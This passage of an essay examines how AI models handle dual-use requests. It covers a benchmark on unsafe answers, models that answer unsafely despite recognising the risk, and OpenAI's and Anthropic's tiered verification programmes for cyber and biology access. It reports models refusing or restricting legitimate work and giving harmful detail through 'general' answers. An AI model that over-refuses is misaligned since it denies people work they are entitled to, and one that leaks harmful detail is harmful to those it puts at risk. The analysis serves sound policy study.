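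Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by how the model had responded. Outright refusals were too rare to include.

| Response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---:|
| Stayed on the original topic but gave only general information | 58% |
| Recast the request as a safer task and answered that concretely | 19% |
| Answered the original request directly | 52% |

The first row is surprising because keeping an answer general is the obvious way to make it safe. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but an overview can still tell someone which weak points to look for. Recasting changes the subject to something the user can legitimately do. If asked how thieves steal cars, a model could explain how to protect one.

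The models chose how to respond to each prompt, so the table doesn't show that recasting would make any given answer three times safer. They may have stayed general on the riskiest prompts, which would make general answers look worse than they are. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 20 models tested. On dual-use prompts, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a harm scale from 0 to 3, while a single human annotator differed from the others' average by 0.56 points. The gap between 58% and 19% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between 58% and 52% may not.

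Other results support the doubts about general answers. Models were less consistently safe when users asked for an explanation or for help with a fault than when they asked for a plan or procedure. An explanation of why something fails can reveal how to make it fail, but asking for one looks less risky than asking for step-by-step instructions.

Some models gave unsafe answers even though they could recognise the risk. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, but not its answers, and asked whether it should answer fully, answer within limits or refuse. Some models often chose to answer fully, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose to limit the answer or refuse, but had not done this when they first answered. Better detection of dangerous requests would not help much with this second kind of failure.

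The benchmark also depends on intent. A model scores well by helping more with the benign version of a task than with the dual-use version, so a model with a perfect score would give more help to anyone who described a harmless purpose, even if the description was false.

### Checking who the user is

Verification programmes use evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

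Their programmes have since become more alike. OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
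| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, reviewing code |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, confirming or writing exploits |

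Higher tiers have stricter checks. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they must also attest that they run background checks. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of its competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

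OpenAI's checks on individuals include government ID and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires these individuals to sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over a trusted account.

Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may also turn an organisation away because of the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements concern where the capabilities might end up, so an organisation can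 be turned away even if everyone who works there is honest.

Programmes for biology are at an earlier stage. In August Anthropic wrote that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. OpenAI has a similar scheme, with a list of approved uses such as vaccine development. Organisations that join must confirm that they have safeguards against misconduct by their staff.

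### What verification proves

A passport check can show who someone is, and a certificate or a client's reference can show what they do for a living, but neither can show what they want from a particular request. A security tester might attack a bank's systems on Monday because the bank has hired him, and a rival bank's on Tuesday because he has a grudge. His passport, job and certificates are the same on both days, and his prompts may be too.

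Verification is still useful because it changes the base rate of attackers. Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 100 of them are attackers. A verification programme admits 8,000 of the defenders and, by mistake, 2 of the attackers.

| | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% |
| Not verified | 1,900 | 98 | 4.9% |
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

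In this example, only about 1 verified user in 4,000 is an attacker, so the company can reasonably answer verified users' requests that it would refuse from a stranger. But the 2 verified attackers could do more damage than the other 98, because their accounts have weaker safeguards. The 1,900 defenders outside the programme are also now in a group where attackers are almost five times as common as before, although the defenders themselves haven't changed. If the company set its refusal threshold by the share of attackers in that group, it would have more reason to refuse these defenders.

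Identity checks also have advantages that don't depend on predicting behaviour. People who have shown a company their passport know that it can name them to the police. The company can also recognise them if they return after a ban, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

Because verification can't establish a user's present purpose, both companies still look for signs of it. OpenAI considers the intended use when it decides whether to approve someone. Its abuse policy prohibits members from doing dual-use cyber work "with malicious intent", without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, whatever the user's tier. It generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review automated flags. These reviewers face the same difficulty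 as the reviewers described earlier, but they know more about the user and can ask an employer whether it ordered a test.

Approved users can still be refused. OpenAI warns that a safety message may appear when its systems flag a request as "offensive, abusive, or too ambiguous to safely complete". A verified tester with an ambiguous request can therefore be in much the same position as before verification.

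### Who gets left out

Independent researchers find many of the flaws in widely used software, but companies can get verified more easily. Anthropic's Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, but writing exploits is covered by Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. Small testing firms can apply, but if they lack a recognised accreditation or similar proof, they need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, among other things. A skilled tester who has just left a large firm to work alone would not qualify for Red Team Access.

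OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on the company's newest and strongest models. An independent researcher who has passed every check still gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Passing the checks can also be difficult. Individuals need a paid plan and a compatible security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI finds someone ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members of Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Large customers can take such problems to their account team, which researchers working alone may not have.

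Some of this burden is justified, such as requiring a security key, because a stolen account with weakened safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. Refusing to explain a decision is harder to justify. Explaining exactly how the checks work could help impostors, but an honest applicant can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can demonstrate more easily than the hospital technician mentioned earlier.

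Most users have no credential to check. No official body can vouch for someone who has forgotten a passcode, a woman describing her stepfather's abuse, or a first-time crime novelist. Sometimes another organisation can do the checking. A phone manufacturer, for instance, can ask for proof of purchase before it unlocks a phone, so a chatbot can send people there whether they own the phone or are stalking its owner. The novelist has no similar place to go, and few people would want to prove their identity before asking how a fictional poisoner might get caught.
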